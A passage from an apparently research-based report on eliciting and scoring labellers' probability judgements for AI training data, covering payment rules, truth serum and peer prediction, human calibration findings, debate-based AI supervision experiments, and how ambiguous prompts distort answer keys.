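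False reports roughly doubled when participants saw the numbers. Much of the increase came from reports that moved towards 50%, which rose from 5.8% to 28.3% of answers on questions where the chance was not 50%. Some participants later explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. This is hedging, but measured risk attitudes did not predict who did it. The calculator helped, so part of the problem was that participants found it hard to combine the two chances into one. Danz and colleagues then removed the belief question and asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of chances. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance.

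They also ran a task much closer to a credit allocation, in which people competed at adding numbers and then gave their probabilities of ranking first, second, third and fourth in a group of four. When participants did not see the incentive numbers, men gave themselves a 15 percentage point higher chance of ranking first than women did, after adjusting for performance. When they saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Explaining the incentives to labellers could flatten real differences in confidence, as the pull towards equal shares does.

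Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Danz and colleagues found a similar problem with the ordinary quadratic rule in their experiments. When people saw the numbers, false reports on chances other than 50% rose from 25.6% to 39.2%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) later reviewed such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular payment rules discourage truthful reports.

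If a developer tells labellers that honesty pays best but leaves out the numbers, those who do the job for weeks will still see what they earn. In another group, participants started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two of ten rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

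Every group in the urn experiment could win the same prize, so the experiment does not show that paying for accuracy is worse than not paying. Evidence on that question is mixed. Earlier studies cited by Danz and colleagues found that proper payments improved reports compared with no payment. According to the research summary *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared payment rules with simply asking people online and found that the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. The binarized rule led to larger errors than asking without any reward for accuracy.

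### Skips, confidence levels and bets

Asking a coarser question can make the incentives steeper and easier to explain. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lets labellers skip any question they are unsure about. Payment depends on gold items, which are questions with known answers that the developer mixes in with the rest. With three gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each gold item the labeller gets right. Skipping a gold item leaves the reward unchanged, and getting any of them wrong reduces it to zero.

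More generally, the developer chooses a confidence threshold T. A correct gold answer multiplies the payment by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. Answering multiplies the expected payment of someone with confidence p by p/T, so it pays more than skipping only if p is above T. Doubling corresponds to a threshold of one half.

Shah and Zhou proved that no other payment works if labellers are to skip exactly when their confidence is below T, and if those who get every attempted gold item wrong are to receive the minimum. At confidence T, answering and skipping must pay the same on average:

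$$T \cdot f(\text{right}) + (1-T)\cdot f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

If the minimum payment is zero, a labeller who gets one gold item wrong and skips the others is paid zero. If they answer one of the skipped items as well, then by the equation the average of the two possible payments must also be zero. Payments cannot be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step for the remaining items shows that one wrong answer must always reduce the payment to zero.

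This strictness keeps payments to careless workers low. In the 80-cent example, someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random earns 10 cents on average. They would average 40 cents if the developer split the 80 cents equally among the gold items and paid for each correct answer.

Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with nine tasks and 35 workers per task and payment method. Workers with a skip option made errors on a much smaller share of the questions they attempted than workers who earned a fixed amount per correct answer. Skipping the hard questions would produce that result by itself, so they also compared majority votes of 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes of workers with the skip option had lower error in most cases, often by half or more, at similar or lower cost. Shah and Zhou call the experiments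 preliminary because workers who see a payment rule for only a few minutes may not understand it.

The scheme also exposes cautious labellers to a large loss. Someone who has earned 40 cents and is 60% sure of the one remaining gold item can skip it and keep the 40 cents, or answer it for an average of 48 cents and a 40% risk of getting nothing. Shah and Zhou argue that workers do so many small tasks that they care about the average. The scheme also assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer. A labeller may know the geography but think the question about the largest US state could equally mean area or population. They then have only a 50% chance of matching the key, so with T at 0.75 they should skip the question, and the developer cannot tell whether they found it ambiguous or didn't know the answer.

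Skips record only whether confidence is above or below a threshold, but a developer can add more confidence levels. One scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* awards 1, 2 or 3 points for a correct answer at low, medium or high confidence, and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one. With confidence p, the three levels earn p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6 on average. Medium earns more than low when p is above two thirds, and high earns more than medium when p is above 0.8. An honest "high" means the labeller is more than 80% sure, but it doesn't distinguish 85% from 99%.

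A series of bets can narrow down a labeller's confidence. For *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (2022), Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues asked 300 workers whether a jackhammer was audible in short, deliberately confusing street recordings. One group only answered yes or no. A second group also stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%, which did not affect their pay. The third group made five choices between winning a bonus if their answer was right and entering a lottery for the same bonus, with the lottery's chance of winning rising from 50% to 90%. One of the five choices, picked at random, determined the bonus. A worker who bet on their answer over the 60% lottery but preferred the 70% lottery counted as 65% confident. Because both options offer the same prize, a worker only has to compare the chances of winning, and caution about money gives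 them no reason to misreport their confidence.

Workers who placed bets or stated their confidence gave more accurate yes-or-no answers than workers who did neither, perhaps because the extra step made them reconsider. Bets were not clearly better than the unpaid confidence question. For single workers, stated confidence was slightly better at ranking recordings with a jackhammer above those without one, though the difference was borderline significant. When Méndez Méndez and colleagues averaged the probabilities of many workers, bets did better. The median worker needed 7.2 minutes for 20 recordings with bets, 7.7 with stated confidence and 6.5 with neither. The ranking results measure discrimination, so they don't show whether bets improve calibration.

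### Payment without an answer key

All of these schemes check labellers' answers against known answers. When there are no known answers, a developer can compare labellers' answers with one another. Paying labellers just for agreeing encourages them to give the answer they expect from others. Two well-known methods try to avoid this.

In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions with a logarithmic rule. The rest rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who choose option k, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, choosing k earns

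$$\ln \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

People who hold an opinion tend to treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than respondents predict on average. Giving their real opinion therefore looks like their best choice. The argument requires many respondents who answer honestly, start with the same beliefs about how common each answer might be, and draw the same conclusions when they share an answer.

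An ambiguous prompt can break the assumption that labellers start with the same beliefs. Suppose 70% of labellers answer Alaska to the question about the largest state and 30% answer California, but most overlook the second reading and the average prediction for California is only 5%. California then earns ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 and Alaska earns ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31. A labeller who notices both readings and thinks area is the natural one can earn more by answering California.

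*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of people's judgements about fair algorithms, used a simplified truth serum for its most subjective multiple-choice question and paid $5 to the top 10% of scorers. The researchers considered this method unsuitable for questions that asked for a number, so they rewarded persuasive written reasons for those. Paying only the top 10% weakens the method's theoretical guarantee, which applies to a person's average score, because it encourages people to take risks for an exceptional score.

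Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, asks only for the labeller's own answer. The developer uses that answer to predict what another labeller will say, and pays the first labeller according to the prediction's score under a proper scoring rule. Suppose two labellers agree 80% of the time on ordinary two-option questions. The developer then predicts with 80% probability that the second labeller will give the same answer as the first. Under the rescaled quadratic rule, the first labeller receives 96 cents if the two agree and 36 cents if they don't. Answering honestly earns 84 cents on average, and giving the opposite answer earns 48.

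This works only if the other labeller is honest and the developer knows how strongly one person's answer predicts another's. If everyone always picks the option listed first, they all earn 96 cents and the labels contain no information. Even without such coordination, an ambiguous prompt can make a dishonest answer earn more, because the 80% agreement rate from ordinary questions may not match what a labeller believes about the others. A labeller who reads "largest" as largest by population, but thinks 70% of others will answer Alaska, can expect to earn 54 cents on average by honestly answering California and 78 cents by answering Alaska.

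The method in *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) relies on weaker assumptions, because it does not require people to share starting beliefs or be indifferent to risk. People bet on how an item's rating will compare with that of a random item. Someone who liked a film, for example, might bet that it will outscore another film of the same type. The method elicits a yes-or-no impression, so it would not be enough for a developer who wants a full credit allocation.

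Credit allocations can be scored without an answer key if the developer wants to know how a crowd would answer, rather than what the labeller thinks is correct. The developer asks labellers to predict the crowd's answers, then draws one other person's single choice at random and applies the quadratic rule as if that choice were correct. A labeller who expects 70% of people to answer Alaska maximises their expected payment by giving it 70 credits, whichever reading they prefer. The choices used for scoring should come from a separate group paid a flat fee, so that its members gain nothing by matching anyone else's answer.

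## How well stated probabilities match accuracy

People's stated probabilities are informative but usually too extreme when checked against a trusted answer key. People are right more often when they feel surer, but answers given with 90% confidence are often right only 70% to 85% of the time. Most of the evidence comes from general-knowledge tests and experiments in which people judge arguments. Few researchers have checked credit allocations against a key.

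### The hard–easy effect

*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the psychological research up to 1980. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and gave the probability that they had chosen correctly. In most tasks people overestimated how much they knew, and the overestimate grew as the task became harder. When they said they were 90% sure, they were typically right 70% to 80% of the time.

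Overconfidence is more common on harder sets of questions and underconfidence on easier ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and Merkle (2009) describes it as ubiquitous in research on confidence. Two of the reviewers had concluded from their own experiments that people are best calibrated on questions they get right about 80% of the time. A developer who finds labellers calibrated on easy gold items could therefore still receive overconfident credits on difficult ones.

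Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) point out that, despite these errors, accuracy rises steadily with stated probability, so people can partly tell when they are right. They suggest that the errors may arise mainly when people turn a feeling of certainty into a number. As evidence, they cite a training programme in which people answered 11 sets of 200 questions and received feedback on their calibration after each set. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, as if people had learned to raise or lower their numbers.

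People are also too certain when they estimate quantities. In an earlier edition of the review, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, but between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside them. Moore and Healy (2008) call this error overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. They distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance and from overrating oneself against other people, and find that it is the most persistent of the three. A labeller who puts too many credits on one option makes a similar mistake.

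### What random error can explain

A labeller's number contains some noise. The same person might give an answer 90 credits today and 75 tomorrow without learning anything in between. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that such noise can make people look both overconfident and underconfident, even if their underlying judgements are perfectly calibrated.

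Suppose a labeller gives 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right and 100 that each have a 90% chance, and can always tell which are which. But when entering the credits, the labeller confuses the two levels a quarter of the time.

| | Entered as 60 | Entered as 90 | Average credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers with a 60% chance | 75 answers | 25 answers | 67.5 |
| 100 answers with a 90% chance | 25 answers | 75 answers | 82.5 |
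| Share that are right | 67.5% | 82.5% | |

Answers entered as 90 are right 82.5% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, but answers with a true 90% chance of being right receive only 82.5 credits on average, which looks like underconfidence. Erev and colleagues saw the same contradiction between two bodies of research. Studies that sorted judgements by true probability had generally found people underconfident, while calibration studies, which sort by stated probability, had found them overconfident.

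The effect is an example of regression to the mean. Let t be the labeller's real confidence, which is calibrated, and let the reported confidence r equal t plus independent noise. If both vary in a bell curve, the calibration curve is a straight line:

$$P(\text{right} \mid r) = m + \rho\,(r - m), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here m is the average confidence, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of real confidence and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise varies as much as the real confidence, ρ is 0.5. With an average confidence of 75%, answers reported at 95% are right 85% of the time, and those reported at 55% are right 65% of the time. The labeller seems overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom.

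Chance can also produce a hard–easy effect. If a calibrated labeller takes several equally difficult 20-question quizzes and is 70% sure of every answer, their scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. They will look overconfident by 10 points on a quiz where they get 12 answers right, and underconfident by 10 points on one where they get 16 right. A researcher who uses these scores to call the first quiz hard and the second easy will find a hard–easy effect, although the quizzes are equally difficult. To avoid this, the researcher can measure difficulty with a separate group of people.

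The limits of the scale also contribute to overconfidence and underconfidence. With two options, confidence in the chosen answer cannot be below 50%, so if people are guessing, any error in their confidence must be overconfidence. If they get every answer right, any error must be underconfidence, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. When people allocate credits among four options, the favourite can receive as few as 25 credits, which leaves more room for errors in both directions.

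Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower stated probabilities leaves their average unchanged, so it cannot explain a gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. In the table, both are 75%. If a group instead averages 80% confidence and 65% accuracy on questions of moderate difficulty, the gap must have another cause. Harvey (1997) also argues that "overconfidence" in the random-error account means something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

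A developer can estimate the noise in stated probabilities by asking the same labeller the same question twice. Averaging several reports reduces this noise, but it does not remove a consistent tendency to state high numbers.

### Trick questions

The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. People often rely on clues that work well in ordinary life, such as the rule that a country's capital is its largest city. A quiz about Australia, Brazil, Canada and Turkey would make anyone who used this rule look badly overconfident, though the rule works for most countries. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) attribute much of the overconfidence in experiments to an unrepresentative selection of questions. Their theory also explains the hard–easy effect, and specifies when each of the two effects should appear, disappear or reverse.

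The 1976 review had already warned about such items, including the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people would get this wrong with some confidence, and if a researcher asks many people only a few questions, one such item can dominate the result. Asking a hundred people a single trick question provides much less evidence about calibration than asking one person a hundred varied questions.

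However, Harvey reports that some overconfidence remains after researchers have dealt with the selection problem. Sieck (2007) reaches the same conclusion, citing Griffin and Tversky (1992). Sieck also describes an experiment in which people received feedback on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test and were less overconfident afterwards, perhaps because they expected more tricks.

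The evidence is less settled for judgements about what people see, the kind image labellers make. According to Harvey, some researchers found only underconfidence in these judgements and concluded that they rest on a different mental process. Others found overconfidence in them as well and argued for a single theory of both kinds of judgement.

### CUB-S: allocations about bird photographs

The CUB-S dataset, from *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to a direct test of credit allocations. Its 89 participants, recruited online through Prolific, each saw two photographs of birds and answered 28 questions about each photograph, on features such as wing colour and beak shape. For each question, they selected the options they found plausible and dragged a bar for each option to show its probability, which produced 4,984 allocations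 in total.

Most labellers had a low ECE, though a few were very poorly calibrated. ECE was low partly because many options were obviously wrong. For example, very few birds are purple, so a labeller who gives purple no credits is nearly always right, and these easy cases lower the average error.

The effect can be large. Suppose questions about wing colour have ten options, and a labeller always gives 80 credits to a favourite, 20 to a second choice and none to the other eight. The favourite is correct 60% of the time, the second choice 30%, and each of the others 1.25%.

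| Credits | Options | How often each is correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 30% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 8 | 1.25% | 0.0125 |

The ECE is 0.04 if all ten options count equally, but 0.20 if only the favourite counts. A developer who sees only the first figure might treat 80 credits on one option as a probability of 0.8, when the option is correct much less often.

Across the CUB-S labellers, small probabilities were too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by giving credits to only a few of the plausible options, and rounded near-certain answers up to 100. The most common entries were 0 and 100, and labellers rarely gave any credits to "buff", a yellowish brown, even when it fitted the bird. A list of options can lead people to spread probability more evenly, but these labellers erred in the opposite direction, probably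 because an option in this interface got nothing unless the labeller selected it.

The two errors are linked because the shares in an allocation must sum to 100, so a labeller who gives too much to the favourite must give too little to something else. Random noise or mistakes in the answer key would also produce this pattern. For example, if a labeller enters only 0 and 100 and is always right, but the key has errors on 5% of the options, the options at 100 will appear correct only 95% of the time, and those at 0 will appear correct 5% of the time.

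The key for CUB-S contained errors of this kind. Collins and colleagues derived the "correct" features from older labels, averaged over all photographs of the same species, and they stress that the result is not definitive. Accurately describing a bird that looks unusual for its species would count against the labeller. But when they checked the allocations by hand, they also found real mistakes by labellers.

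The researchers' models had misclassified half of the photographs, so the sample was probably harder than ordinary labelling work. Labellers also had little financial reason to be precise, because everyone received the bonus meant to encourage good predictions, which raised pay from $9 to $10 an hour. The study therefore shows what ordinary online workers produce with a convenient interface and weak incentives, but not how well they could do under a proper scoring rule. CIFAR-10S can't show this either, because its labellers were predicting how other people would answer.

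### People who judge arguments

Some of the best data on human calibration comes from research on debate as a way to supervise AI. In these experiments, a judge who does not see the evidence directly chooses between two answers based on what others argue. The judge states a probability for each answer, which amounts to allocating credit between two options.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. In a debate, two people or two copies of the language model GPT-4 who could read the story argued for opposite answers and showed the judge short quotations. In a "consultancy", a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask for more rounds before giving final probabilities.

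| Who argued | Sessions | Judge was right | ECE of final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Two AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| One AI adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Small samples inflate these figures. Perfectly calibrated judges who spread their answers evenly over five confidence bands would still have an ECE of about 0.06 in 154 sessions and about 0.08 in 76. The measured values are all higher, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 may be partly due to chance.

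Calibration curves that include both final judgements and the probabilities judges gave in earlier rounds show that judges were overconfident above 90% in all four conditions. Below 90%, they were underconfident when two people debated and overconfident when one person advised them. In debates between people, final judgements with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

Faulty questions explain part of that last gap. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the answer in the key was correct. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an ideal judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. But the researchers had told judges to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and had explained how the questions were created. A well-calibrated judge would have allowed for some faulty questions and seldom given a probability as high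 as 95%.

The judges had a reason to be honest, though not a financial one. They received hourly pay whatever their answers, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard by the average of

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they had asked to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6 before the penalty for length. The screen showed judges what they would score if either answer proved correct, and they learned the right answer after every session.

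The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies, where one person advised the judge. Without the penalty for extra rounds, these become roughly −0.8 and −1.05. A judge who was right as often as this group but always said 84% for the chosen answer in debates would have scored −0.63, and one who always said 74% in consultancies would have scored −0.83. The judges would therefore have scored better by stating a single figure for each format instead of varying their confidence, because a few very confident mistakes lowered their scores more than their correct distinctions raised them. In consultancies they scored no better than someone who always said 50%, despite being right about three times in four. A judge doesn't know the group's accuracy in advance, but a developer who has measured it could make this correction.

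Judges may have made some of their confident mistakes because they stopped too soon. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had ended the session after one round or just after changing their minds, before the other side could reply. All the judges faced the same ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking made them better calibrated. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, were also far from typical labellers, since most were members of a university debating team or researchers on the project.

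A later experiment with similar questions found the opposite error, underconfidence, in judgements of debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), 21 people made 953 judgements of arguments by AI models about 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. When the researchers discarded debate judgements with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on those was 94%. The discarded judgements were therefore right about 77% of the time, although the judges had stated less than 75% confidence in each.

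Several features of the experiment favoured underconfidence. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every earlier reader with enough time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so the answer key was more reliable than in the 2023 experiment. The judges were highly accurate, and the hard–easy effect predicts underconfidence at that level of accuracy. They also could not state more than 95%, so anyone who was certain had to understate their confidence. Finally, the researchers had trained 30 people and kept as judges those who agreed best with one another and explained their answers well.

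GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts as the people and was consistently overconfident. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction estimated from human judges will also work for a model judge, or vice versa.

### How an AI adviser changes confidence

Labellers increasingly work with AI tools that suggest or defend an answer. Measuring how this help affects calibration requires recording people's confidence before and after they receive it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Judges first marked a claim as true or false and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They judged it again after three rounds with either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Each format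 produced 448 sessions.

The judges' Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The judges did worse than that before any help, and did better only after debate.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score separates the effect of accuracy from that of confidence. The third column of figures in the table gives the Brier score minus the score for always stating the group's accuracy, which equals the calibration part minus the discrimination part.

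| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration part minus discrimination part | Score for always stating the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.039 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.021 | 0.210 |
| Before single adviser | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.029 | 0.237 |
| After single adviser | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.095 | 0.240 |

A little over half of the improvement with debate came from higher accuracy, and the rest came from better use of confidence. With a single adviser, accuracy hardly changed and nearly all of the damage came from worse use of confidence, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

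The judges often adopted the adviser's answer even when it was wrong. They switched in 75% of sessions when a correct adviser contradicted their wrong answer, and in 51% when an incorrect adviser contradicted their right answer. Confidence also rose among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the session, by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with debate.

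All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully, so practice and selection may have helped the debate group. Comparing each group with its own starting point is safer, and the two groups began with almost the same Brier score.

On a true-or-false question, 30% confidence in one's own answer would mean that the opposite answer is more likely. Yet the rates at which judges changed their answers imply that about half of the initial answers given with 0 to 40% confidence were right (57% in the debate group and 49% in the other). Many of these judges were evidently using a low number to mean that they had little idea, as people do with "fifty-fifty". A credit allocation avoids this confusion because a judge who puts 30 credits on "true" sees the other 70 on "false".

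Rahman and colleagues chose claims whose false versions sounded plausible and on which people's existing beliefs might mislead them. The answer key was relatively strong, since it was based on checks against scientific articles. But the claims were deliberately difficult, and people tend to be overconfident on difficult items (the hard–easy effect), so the scores are likely to be worse than on routine labelling.

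The AI adviser and debaters in this experiment used GPT-4o, a model much weaker than current ones. Better models could widen the difference between the formats. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges chose the right answer more often when AI debaters were made more persuasive, but less often when single advisers were. This doesn't show whether human confidence would change in the same way, but a labelling tool that argues for one answer is much more like the single adviser than the debate.

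### Individuals and experts

An average calibration curve can hide large differences between people. The CUB-S labellers ranged from well calibrated to very poorly calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that about a third of the people in their training experiments used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right in all 36 human debates they judged, so any confidence below 100% made them underconfident on those debates.

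Conditions can widen or narrow these differences. Khan and colleagues found that judges' average Brier scores varied less in debates than in consultancies. The extra variation came mainly from consultancies in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Only some judges saw through these arguments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among people with mainstream views, but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics.

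Part of the apparent variation is due to chance. Each CUB-S labeller gave only 56 allocations, and by the same calculation as for the debate judges, a perfectly calibrated labeller would still have an ECE of about 0.09 for the favourite option. A developer who ranks labellers on so few items will reward some for luck, and the top labellers will tend to score worse on the next test.

Weather forecasters are the classic example of calibrated experts. The 1976 review found them quite well calibrated and linked this to years of giving probabilities every day. They also predict the same kind of event repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Most labellers have none of these advantages. Their questions vary, and they may never learn which answers were correct.

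Expertise in assessing probabilities improves calibration less than one might expect. In one early experiment, people with this expertise adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions better than two other groups did, but still far too little. Knowing the subject does not guarantee good calibration either. A specialist will usually get more answers right than a crowd worker, but may be underconfident on easy items and as overconfident as anyone else on the hardest ones.

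No experiment described here had specialists and crowd workers allocate credits on the same questions, so it is uncertain how much better specialists' credits would be. Results from one task also may not carry over to another. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, training improved calibration on the trained task and modestly on several related ones, but had no effect on two others. A developer who wants to know whether a labeller's 80 means an 80% chance of being right therefore needs gold items from the same task, with the same mix of easy and difficult questions.

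## What an allocation means when more than one answer is acceptable

Gold items can show how often a labeller is right when they give an answer 80 credits, but only if each item has a single correct answer. Some prompts have several correct answers, and others have a different answer for each reading. Labellers may split their credits on such prompts even when they have no doubt about the facts.

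### Three reasons for a 50–50 split

Suppose three labellers each split their credits evenly between two of four options. The first can't decide whether the Danube rises in Germany or Austria. The second sees "Name a prime below 10", with 3, 7, 8 and 9 as the options, and knows that 3 and 7 are both right. The third sees "What is the capital of Georgia?" and knows that Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta that of the US state, but can't tell which Georgia the question means.

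| Prompt | What the labeller doubts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the Danube rise? | The fact | An atlas |
| Name a prime below 10 | Nothing | Nothing needs settling |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | The meaning of the question | Asking whoever wrote it |

A developer who converts all three allocations into probabilities of 0.5 records the same uncertainty for each labeller, even though two of them know all the relevant facts.

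Well-made multiple-choice tests avoid the problem with the primes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, point out that most questions of interest have many correct responses. The multiple-choice format offers one of them alongside options that are all wrong, so a careful test writer would never list both 3 and 7. Labelling tasks often don't ensure that only one option is correct. For example, if the options are responses written by language models, several may be equally good.

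### Adding up over readings

With an ambiguous prompt, the credits mix beliefs about the question with beliefs about the answer. If r is a reading and k an option, the share on option k is

$$q_k = \sum_r P(r)\,P(k \mid r),$$

the probability of each reading times the probability of the answer under that reading, added up over all readings. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 70% chance that "Georgia" means the country, and is fairly but not completely sure of both capitals.

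| Option | If the country (70%) | If the US state (30%) | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | 90% | 0% | 63 |
| Batumi | 10% | 0% | 7 |
| Atlanta | 0% | 80% | 24 |
| Savannah | 0% | 20% | 6 |

The 63 credits on Tbilisi don't determine the two beliefs behind them. A labeller who is 90% sure that the question is about the country, but only 70% sure that its capital is Tbilisi, would also give it 63. The rest of the allocation helps because each city belongs to only one reading. Tbilisi and Batumi together have 70 credits, so the labeller gives the country reading a probability of 70%. This doesn't work when an option is plausible under both readings. Texas is the second-largest US state by both area and population, so credits on Texas in answer to "Which is the largest US state?" could come from doubt about either ranking.

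The formula also assumes that the labeller has noticed every reading. Someone who never thinks of the US state would give Tbilisi 90 credits and Batumi 10, just as they would if the question were clear.

### Why credits can't record "both are right"

A prompt with several correct answers breaks the link between credits and the chance of being right. Let $a_k$ be the probability that option k is acceptable. Each option can be acceptable regardless of the others, so these probabilities need not sum to one. Their sum is the number of acceptable options that the labeller expects:

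$$\sum_k a_k = \text{expected number of acceptable options}$$

For the labeller torn between Germany and Austria, the probabilities sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the credits match them. For the primes, the probabilities sum to 1 + 1 = 2, and the labeller has to halve both because credits must sum to 100. If the developer replaced 8 with 5, a third prime, the even share for each would fall to 33 credits, although the labeller would be as certain about 3 as before.

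Separate ratings remove this limit. The labeller rates from 0 to 100 how likely each option is to be acceptable, and can give 100 to both 3 and 7. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, make the same distinction for the shares of people who choose each label. The shares sum to one if a task allows only one label per item, but if it allows several, each label becomes a separate yes-or-no question with shares $P_k$ and $1 - P_k$, so the $P_k$ need not sum to one.

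| State of mind | Credits | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Torn between Germany and Austria | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Sure that 3 and 7 are both prime | 50, 50 | 100, 100 |
| Unsure which Georgia, any reasonable reading counts | 50, 50 | 100, 100 |
| Unsure which Georgia, only the writer's intention counts | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Separate ratings therefore solve the problem with the primes but not the one with Georgia, where the ratings depend on how the instructions define an acceptable answer. To distinguish an unclear question from an unknown fact, the developer also has to ask labellers about the possible readings of the question. Separate ratings also allow labellers to contradict themselves. On a question with one correct answer, a labeller could give 80 to Germany and 60 to Austria, which a fixed total would have prevented.

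### What a single answer key does to the measurements

Ambiguous gold items can make a well-calibrated labeller look badly calibrated. Suppose a labeller who is asked for the capital of Georgia knows both capitals, and puts 70 credits on Tbilisi and 30 on Atlanta because they think the country is the likelier reading. If the key uses the likelier reading for every question like this, the labeller's 70-credit answers are all right, and the labeller looks underconfident by 30 percentage points. If the key always uses the other reading, those answers are all wrong, and the labeller looks overconfident by 70 points. The labeller looks calibrated only if the key uses the likelier reading for 70% of such questions.

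This distortion can hide a real error in the opposite direction. Suppose the labeller's 70-credit answers include 20 to clear questions and 20 to ambiguous ones, and the key always matches the reading the labeller prefers.

| Answers with 70 credits | Number | Match the key | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Ambiguous questions | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% |

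The labeller seems slightly underconfident overall but is overconfident by 20 points on the clear questions. If a developer raised the 70s to 75 to correct the overall underconfidence, the credits on the clear questions would get worse.

Payment adds to the problem. With a maximum bonus of $1 under the rescaled quadratic rule, a labeller earns 91 cents for the 70–30 allocation when the key lists Tbilisi, but the full dollar for putting all 100 credits there. Labellers who learn which answers the key tends to list will stop reporting the ambiguity.

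One remedy is to let the key contain several answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for testing language models. It calls a task indeterminate if some items have more than one correct response, and gives two causes. The instructions can be ambiguous, meaning they don't provide enough information to settle on one interpretation, or vague, meaning they don't make clear where to draw a line. In the paper's example, the task is to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch person may know it as a wartime slur and answer yes.

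The framework replaces the single key answer with a valid response set V, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. If $\hat y$ is the model's response and y the key's answer, the two ways of scoring are

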